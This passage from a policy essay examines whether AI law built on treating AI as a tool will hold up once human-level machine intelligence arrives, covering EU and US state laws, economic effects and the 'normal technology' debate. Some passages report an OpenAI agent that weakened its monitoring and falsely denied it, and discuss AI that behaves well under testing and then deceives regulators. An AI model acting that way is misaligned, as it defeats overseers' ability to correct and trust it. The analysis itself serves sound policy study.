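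This gap does not depend on HLMI, and lawmakers could close it without starting again. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would find that hard to verify, so the developer's duties could instead begin once a system has used a set total of computing power. That total is easier to check but, like the Act's training threshold, is only a rough guide to danger. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours regular risk assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model at its release. That would suit the all-AI firm, because the systems that most need assessing are the ones working as its staff.

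### A century of progress in a decade

The last tool assumption is that there will be time to learn from accidents. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could make this false by compressing a century of technological progress into ten years. Their argument has five steps:

1. *Human research effort grows slowly.* It increases by about 4% a year.
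2. *AI research effort grows much faster.* Each year, AI of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run, and the computing power available to run it grows 2.5 times. Together these allow 25 times as much AI work, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.
3. *AI will match total human research effort.* They think this is likely within two decades and could happen well within one.
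4. *AI research effort will keep growing after that.* In their conservative case, training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade.
5. *That is more than enough.* A century of progress in a decade would need roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of it.

The figure of 600 comes from a standard economic model:

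growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating some of one another's work when they work at the same time. The negative power of A accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. To make progress ten times faster, S must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, S must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620.

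The fifth step is the weakest, because the formula assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for laboratories and experiments, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative case. In a footnote, however, they try a different formula, in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. Under that formula, ten million times the effort gives growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that would count as ten times the normal pace. They concede that the case is then no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

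Physical limits could be stricter still. If a tenth of research had to proceed at today's speed, research as a whole could never go more than ten times faster. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, however well it is designed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than others, and that AI would choose and design experiments far better. Their argument makes a large acceleration plausible, but the case for a tenfold one depends on a formula that nobody can test at that scale.

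If the acceleration did come, the firm itself might cope well, because its engineers could correct a faulty product within the hour. Legislators could not speed up as much. The EU took about three years to pass the AI Act. If technology advanced ten times faster, 30 years' worth of change at the current pace would fit into that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

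MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for a future superintelligent AI that shares human aims. For example, there is little point in searching for drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far faster. But other problems would arrive before such an AI did. A small group might use less advanced AI to seize a government, and would then control whatever AI came next.

Some solutions are also available only for a limited time. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules on autonomous weapons or resources in space could set lasting precedents. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. Until then, the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous fortune to a 20% chance of all of it.

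Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, is more sceptical of planning this far ahead. He expects years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and thinks most detailed policy written now for superintelligence will miss the point. He would rather protect governments' ability to make good decisions when the time comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse largely agree with him on that, since they too want officials who understand AI and can use it.

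### Wages, taxes and bargaining power

The firm could obey every AI law and still weaken institutions that depend on people having jobs. The following invented accounts, in millions of euros, compare it with a firm that sells the same product but employs people:

| | Human staff | AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Cost of AI | 0 | 10 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
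| Profit | 20 | 70 |
| Taxes on wages, at 40% | 24 | 0 |
| Tax on profit, at 25% | 5 | 17.5 |
| Total tax | 29 | 17.5 |

Profit more than triples, but tax revenue falls by 40%, just as the former staff may need unemployment benefits. If competition then forced the firm to cut its prices until profit fell back to 20 million, it would pay only 5 million in tax. The gain would go to its customers, and the government would have to tax their spending to recover any of it.

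A government could respond by changing what it taxes. In the first case, a profit tax of about 41% would replace all the lost revenue, and an economy full of such firms would probably be much richer. But the government would have to pass the new taxes while the owners were gaining wealth and influence, and the owners might move the firm to a country that taxed it less. Like the bargain between the two superpowers, such a tax may be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will pay it.

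Workers would also lose bargaining power. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, but this firm would need no workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if wages become a small share of income, most income will go to the owners of capital and land. Ownership is already much less equal than income, and people without property would find it harder to gain influence through work. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar danger in government. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but obedient machines could replace them.

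HLMI would not necessarily leave everyone unemployed. If computing power were scarce, employers might use the machines for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But they would still have little reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that wage might not be enough to live on. Jobs in which customers want a human would be an exception.

The political effects could come sooner than the economic ones. Leicht expects AI that can do remote work to displace office workers in every region, including wealthy people with political influence. He fears their anger could lead to anything from a crackdown on AI to benefits the state cannot afford. Their influence is also the best reason for hope, because workers who could no longer strike could still vote, and they would greatly outnumber the owners. Slow adoption would give them and their governments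 longer to adjust.

### Problems that need more than HLMI

Some of the firm's problems follow from the definition of HLMI once companies adopt it, while others need further assumptions about how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves or what it wants:

| Problem | What it requires besides HLMI |
|---|---|
| Rules that begin at sale miss the most important systems | Nothing; this can happen before HLMI |
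| Human supervisors cost more and judge less well than machines | Nothing |
| No employees remain to report wrongdoing | Adoption by the firm |
| Taxes on wages shrink and strikes lose their force | Adoption across much of the economy |
| People cannot follow the work even with full access to it | AI far more able than people, not just better |
| Technology moves decades ahead between one law and the next | Research effort that keeps growing rapidly, with few physical delays |
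| AI staff deceive the directors and regulators | Goals that conflict with those of the people in charge |

Rapid self-improvement would make the large gap in ability and the very fast change more likely, but both could happen without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would accelerate itself through better software alone, and their conservative case does not assume this.

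Conflicting goals differ from the other assumptions because they would undermine the remedies for the other problems. Rost finds serious problems with oversight even when assuming that the AI is trying to do its job. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a system with other aims might behave well during testing and pursue those aims later. In the all-AI firm, the systems that build the product also test it, write its documents and report its faults. If they shared such an aim, they could give the regulator a complete and convincing set of false records. The directors could still turn to their outside auditor, provided it did not share that aim.

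## How quickly AI law has been changing

The fourth premise of the argument for early action is that if legislators wait until HLMI arrives to correct a bad law, the correction may come too late. If they could correct it within weeks, they would have little reason to prepare now. Since 2021, governments have passed, weakened and postponed enough AI law to show how fast they move and what slows them down.

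### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) applies to AI a dilemma about controlling technology that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is very expensive. If a country let AI systems manage its hospitals, it could bring back the human managers after a month, but after 15 years most of them would have retired and nobody would have trained successors.

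The pacing problem is the tendency of law to lag behind technology. It often appears together with Collingridge's dilemma, but the two have different remedies. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem but would still face the dilemma, because in a technology's early years it would not know which laws to pass.

How hard AI is to change depends partly on how people have distributed and used it. A developer can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that the public has downloaded. A firm that has replaced its staff with AI cannot easily stop using it. If employers adopted HLMI slowly, governments would still have some time to fix problems after it arrived.

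### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, after three days of almost continuous talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after it was proposed, but most of its duties did not yet apply.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents and access to a model, order changes, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

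The strict duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but they were postponed because the technical standards and many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties were late. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

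The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council also made clear that a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could still be exempt years later.

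Europe took 39 months to turn its proposal into law, and it will need another 40 to prepare the standards and authorities for the first duties on high-risk AI systems. Even if a government rewrote its rules in the week HLMI arrived, it would still have to find inspectors and tell them what to measure.

The same amendment also contains Europe's fastest fix to its AI law. In January 2026, manipulated sexual images made with Grok, an AI tool on the social network X, caused a scandal. A ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent applied from 2 December, less than 11 months later. This was an easy case because the harm was obvious and the ban did not have to wait for new technical standards. Rules for AI systems that work as managers or researchers would be harder to agree on.

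### Three American states

California enacted a frontier AI law on its second attempt. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its successor, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

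The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

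The law drops three of the six tool assumptions:

- *A fixed purpose.* It applies only to models designed for general use, although developers must still list each model's intended uses.
- *A human between output and effect.* The risks it covers include a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes its developer's control.
- *Risk that begins at release.* Developers must assess the dangers of models that only their own staff use.

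The law partly drops the assumption that a model's behaviour stays stable. Developers must review their plans every year, but they must publish a new report only when they release a new or substantially modified model. The law still assumes that somebody identifiable is responsible.

It also still depends on there being time to learn from accidents, and it counts few events as critical safety incidents. Most kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not qualify. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can qualify even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The case of the agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring might or might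 not meet that test.

California's legislators expected to revise the law. From January 2027, a state department must advise them every year on whether the law's definitions still fit the most advanced models and their developers. They also left some risks for later, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

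New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with text taken almost word for word from California's law, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office, funded by large developers, to carry out the law. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement identifying its owners.

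Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must meet competence requirements and be screened for conflicts of interest. These audit rules partly address Kwon and Casper's complaint that regulators would see only a developer's own summary of its tests. The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's, so they drop the same tool assumptions.

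Having a text to copy helped the later states. California had partly copied the companies, since SB 53 required the largest developers to publish safety plans, which they were already doing voluntarily. Nobody has comparable experience of supervising a firm staffed entirely by AI systems, so the first law on such firms could take much longer.

Moving quickly also meant making concessions. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Anthropic's revenue in September was running at $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that revenue, the EU's 3% penalty would be almost $2 billion.

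### Promises and guidance

Governments can act faster when they do not have to pass a law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The name is misleading because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

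The Accord and the Illinois law both call for outside auditors. Under the Accord, companies are supposed to hire theirs within three months of signing, a year before audits become compulsory in Illinois. But a company can hire an auditor and give it little to examine, and the Accord imposes no fine for breaking a promise. The Accord may be most useful as practice for the auditors, if they learn their work in 2027 and the law then obliges companies to let them continue.

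Europe has already used a promise in this way. For a year after the duties for general-purpose models began, the AI Office could not enforce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had all signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which guided compliance in the meantime, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Governments produced guidance on agents just as quickly. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) describes three documents from May 2026, none of them binding:

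- *Five countries, 1 May.* Security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to limit agents' permissions, record what they do and require a person's approval for riskier actions.
- *China, 8 May.* Three government bodies distinguished decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's permission, and decisions it may make alone. Users should know about the last kind and keep ultimate control over them.
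- *Singapore, 20 May.* An updated framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and data according to how independent it is and whether its actions can be undone. It also recommends monitoring agents continuously after release.

None of the three depends on an agent having a fixed purpose. Singapore's framework also drops the assumption that an agent's behaviour is stable. China's framework keeps a person in charge, which would be harder if the agent understood the decision much better than its user did.

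Older frameworks contain less about agents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) matched a list of AI risks to 18 outside frameworks and concluded that the major regulations predate the widespread use of agents. The dates support this. The main American risk framework appeared in January 2023 and its supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The AI Act entered into force that August, and the Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature in September. All of these came before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with a time horizon of one hour, in February 2025. A year later the horizon was 12 hours.

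Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. An old rule can also cover a new system, and Nannini and colleagues read the AI Act's definition as broad enough to include agents. The dates suggest that lawmakers had not seen agents at work, but they are weaker evidence that the laws fail to apply to them.

### The rules beside the forecasts

The table sets the starting dates of these rules beside some of the main forecasts. Several of the forecasts concern milestones short of HLMI.

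| Date | Rules | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| August 2026 | The EU can enforce its duties for general-purpose models | |
| December 2026 | EU ban on sexual images; Accord deadline for hiring auditors | |
| January 2027 | RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect; Accord's minimum standards due | |
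| During 2027 | | 10% chance of HLMI by this year (AI Impacts, 2023 round); "intelligence explosion" (Kokotajlo, November 2026) |
| December 2027 | EU high-risk duties begin for listed uses | |
| January 2028 | Illinois audits begin | |
| Spring 2028 | | Automated Coder (simple calculation with Kokotajlo's August inputs) |
| August 2028 | EU high-risk duties begin for regulated products | |
| End of 2028 | | Chance of AI better than any human expert: about 20% (Erdil), over 50% (Kokotajlo) |
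| 2042 | | Median for HLMI (AI Impacts, 2024 round) |
| 2073 | | Median for automation of all human work (Adamczewski) |

Suppose HLMI arrived in autumn 2027, in 2042 or in 2073, and that nobody had repealed or replaced the current rules:

| Rules | Autumn 2027 | 2042 | 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force for 2 years | About 17 years old | About 48 years old |
| EU, high-risk systems | Not yet in force | About 14 years old | About 45 years old |
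| California's SB 53 | In force for nearly 2 years | 16 years old | 47 years old |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force for months | 15 years old | 46 years old |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force, without audits | 15 years old | 46 years old |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, a year old | Only if companies still keep to it | Only if companies still keep to it |
| Guidance on agents | Advice only | Advice, probably out of date | Advice, probably out of date |

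If high-level machine intelligence arrived early, it would come before the rules that rely most on the assumption that AI is a tool. Europe's duties for high-risk systems would not have started, and the laws in force would mostly be the newer ones, which already cover general models and internal use. Enforcement of those laws would be weak. The American laws have small fines, Illinois would not yet require audits, and the EU's AI Office would have had its powers for little more than a year.

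With a middle or late arrival, governments would have had at least 15 years to amend these laws. Slow legislation would then be a weaker explanation for failure, although Collingridge's dilemma would remain if companies and public services had come to depend on AI in the meantime. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for people who expect HLMI soon or with little warning.

### What foreign policy experts expect

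*AI and the Next Global Order*, a 2026 survey of experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that most expect governments to fall behind AI. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, would have kept up with it by 2035. More than 80% rated the likely coherence of international rules in 2035 below 50 on a scale of 100, and the median rating was 29.

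CFR emailed the survey to its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes between 30 April and 16 June. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section. Brandt and Segal say in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the survey was not meant to represent the wider population. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. The survey closed before the EU's amendment took effect and before companies signed the White House Accord. The survey is useful evidence of how pessimistic the foreign policy world is, but weaker evidence of how fast a state legislature can move.

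CFR's summary says that more than 70% of respondents saw a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. But respondents were rating how far each of seven possible events would shift governance if it happened. More than 70% said an accident would make international rules more coherent, and a binding treaty scored similarly. If accidents are what prompt governments to act, fixing the rules depends on the first serious accident being small enough to recover from.

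### Speed against binding force

METR's measurements give a rough idea of how far AI can advance while legislators work. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it becomes about seven times as long in the year that SB 53 took from introduction to effect. Over the 39 months that the AI Act took, it would become more than 500 times as long. This growth matters less for a rule that applies to any very capable model than for one that lists particular uses, because the first needs fewer amendments as AI improves.

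Regulators can also act before the law changes by using powers they already have. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, the same month the images appeared. That law dates from 2022 and governs online platforms, whether or not they use AI. An existing power like this is both fast and binding, and neither the Accord nor the AI Act has been both.

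However, relying on an older law works only where that law happens to apply. The Digital Services Act applied to Grok because Grok was part of a large social network, and it would not apply to an AI manager inside a private firm. Even in the Grok case, European lawmakers decided they also urgently needed an explicit ban.

The measures passed quickly have therefore mostly been promises, advice, narrow bans or laws that other states had already drafted. Governments could probably extend a reporting duty to a new kind of AI within a year of its arrival. An inspection system with its own standards and trained staff takes longer, and Europe's will have taken more than six years when the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The fourth premise looks sound for that kind of rule.

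Some delays remain even with the AI Office in place. When a national authority asks the Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon nearly doubles in four months.

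## Arguments for continuing to treat AI as a tool

Some people defend policy that treats AI as a tool because they expect AI to remain one. Others want governments or companies to keep AI a tool because they expect it to become something else otherwise. Both groups want people to stay in control, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how far governments should limit what companies build.

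### AI as normal technology

The best-known case that AI will remain a tool comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they compare AI with electricity. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, but to change society over decades and under human control. Their argument has four premises:

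1. *Ability differs from use.* Researchers invent better AI methods, companies build products from them, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work. AI has most of its effect only after the last of these stages.
2. *The later stages are slow.* They move at the speed at which people, firms and laws change, even if AI itself improves very quickly.
3. *Control does not require equal intelligence.* People can limit and supervise systems that outperform them at particular tasks.
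4. *Resilience works better than restriction.* Harm comes mostly from how people use AI, so governments should strengthen society's defences instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI.

### How long adoption takes

Factories gained little when their owners first replaced steam engines with electric generators but changed nothing else. The gains came once owners realised electricity could carry power to any part of a building, and rearranged their factories around the production line. That took about 40 years, and firms also had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

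Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified.

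Usage figures also suggest that AI is spreading slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is higher, at 5.7%, but it measures work tasks rather than hours. AI's share of work is still small, but it has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

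Narayanan applied the argument to programmers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in July. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast:

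1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

This explains how a huge gain in coding can leave most engineers employed. But the explanation depends on AI not speeding up the other two thirds of their work, and OpenAI already advertises an agent that installs and tests software.

Narayanan also reports that reliability has lagged behind ability. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time at the same 70% of tasks, so an employer could give it only those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Benchmarks give both agents the same score. GPT-5 fell between the two in METR's tests, passing some tasks every time and others only sometimes.

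### Alexander's estimate of the gap

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that once AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs, there is a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread through the jobs where it was invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure he considers. Adoption could be faster still if AI installed itself and trained the staff. Regulation could slow it, although Alexander thinks regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

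Alexander gives even odds that adoption will take more than a decade. That is not very far from the view of Narayanan, who in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) still expected the change to take decades. They differ more over what AI will be able to do in the meantime. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from being able to do most knowledge jobs to being smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields. In most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses the best people while most knowledge workers are still doing their jobs without it.

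Narayanan and Kapoor think this would not change much, because in their view the benefits and risks of AI come from deploying it, not from developing it. That is doubtful for the companies that build AI, which can put a new model to work on the day they finish training it. A model can help to design its successor before other businesses, such as law firms, have reorganised to use it. In the four cases that Anthropic disclosed this year, its models broke into real systems during security tests, not because a customer had adopted them.

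*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but no electric motor could manage a factory.

The adoption argument is still a good reason to expect payrolls and tax revenue from wages to shrink well after AI gains the abilities that cause those losses, which would give governments some time to respond. The argument is much less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies.

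### Control without equal intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of theirs from tools and knowledge. Someone from the distant past would find us superintelligent, although our brains are much the same. In their view AI is another such tool, so AI working alone has to compete with people who are using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a superior mind that people must find a way to contain.

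Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to an AI because fast calculation decides the game. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because researchers can test them.

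Nor do they want a person to approve every action, which they expect to end in rubber-stamping. They borrow methods from engineering and computer security instead:

- *Least privilege* gives a system access only to what its task requires.
- *Circuit breakers* stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. American stock markets added new ones after the sudden crash of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
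- *Reversible actions* let people undo a mistake.
- *Layered supervision* uses a simpler and more reliable AI to watch a more capable one.

This part of their case has held up well. Restricted permissions would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents from weakening the company's monitoring, and the limits that Nannini and colleagues recommend for agents work the same way. Such methods help less when the harm comes from a bad decision the system is allowed to make, as when an AI manager wastes a budget it has authority over.

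Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to discover an AI system's bad judgement before it matters, because firms try systems on minor tasks first. For example, a robot that shoplifts when told to fetch paperclips quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. A system that behaves well only while people are testing it would defeat this safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it as well as to make it possible. The OpenAI agent falsely denied weakening its monitoring and was found out, which supports both parts of their view.

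Narayanan thinks nobody should allow a firm run entirely by AI. He calls a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", even if the AI has exactly the aims its makers intended. Many people would agree, but this is a judgement about what should happen, not a prediction. The original essay also admits that letting AI carry out increasingly large tasks from start to finish will be an "ever-present temptation". Its authors expect the risk of costly errors to hold firms back, with help from regulation. Whether AI remains a tool therefore depends partly on laws that governments have yet to pass.

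### Resilience instead of restriction

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calls a measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the better the justification it needs.

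Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is that limits on access to AI would soon fail. Controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main methods for building AI are widely known, and they think a rival state could match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control which models, and perhaps even which research, companies publish. A society that relied on such controls would be badly exposed if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

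Resilience means preparing to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, so email filters and secure browsers are a better defence than blocking the model from writing emails. Companies that make synthetic genetic material can screen their orders whether or not a customer planning harm had help from AI. Freely available programs have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made them part of standard protection.

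Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can use AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that delaying the spread of a new AI ability by a few months could help them prepare. Resilience also requires many agencies to pass budgets and cooperate, which they say the American government does badly. If it takes years to secure the country's hospitals, the work has to begin well before the most capable attackers arrive. Their argument against drastic restrictions therefore also supports acting early, though not planning around HLMI in particular.

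### Their reading of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view this year. *At a glance* lists a June essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, and an August one whose title states that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They called resilience the most neglected defence and said that existing institutions need serious reform.

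In July Narayanan said the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that builds better versions of itself. He does not expect even self-improving AI to make people redundant at once. It might still lack human creativity, and a new drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

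Evidence since the summer has weakened their case on that point. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the development of better AI. In July Narayanan also thought AI was nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great discoveries. Four months later Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan could fairly answer that he had expected AI to do best where a computer can check the result, as it can with a proof. But his more general claim about creativity now looks much less secure.

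### Is AGI a distraction?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that the concept distorts digital policy. He traces fears of AGI to three mistaken assumptions: that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited in scope, that machines will have desires and a will to survive, and that superior calculation brings power over resources and institutions. He would rather governments dealt with particular applications of computing.

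HLMI does not depend on any of these ideas. It only requires machines to do existing work better and more cheaply. A benefits office that replaced its staff with such machines would struggle to supervise them even if the machines had no desires. Mueller's third point is still a useful correction, because even a brilliant system needs money, equipment and legal permission to do most things.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI attracts investment and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that AI already does. According to a report it cites, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Eric Schmidt has used the hope that AI will solve climate change to defend building more data centres. The institute thinks warnings of human extinction also serve AI companies, by making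 flawed products seem all-powerful. It points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the American government spent a billion dollars trying and failing to achieve general advances in AI.

Claims about AGI can be true even when companies profit from them. Most of the academics who answered AI Impacts' survey were not selling AGI, and together they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The AI Now Institute cites another survey, in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That is evidence about the method more than the date, since a new method could come soon. The institute also endorses scholars who say that AI can only reflect or remix what people have made, but the Riemann proof is hard to describe that way.

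The claim that AGI draws attention from present harms is harder to judge. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring programs while enforcing those for the most powerful models, as one would expect if the claim were true. But it postponed them because standards and authorities were not ready, and the same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The institute's suspicion is most useful as a reason to discount the predictions of company heads, the only group whose forecasts Todd found to be mostly too optimistic.

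O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, gave technical reasons for doubt that we can now check. He thought the rising cost of training would be hard to sustain, especially if investors lost their enthusiasm. Investors stayed enthusiastic, and the leading companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. He also wrote that scientists deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to AI, because they had recast their problems to suit it. That is still partly true, since Alpöge guided much of the Riemann proof, but it leaves out most of what Claude did. O'Shaughnessy's complaint that AI fabricates facts and gives unreliable answers has held up better.

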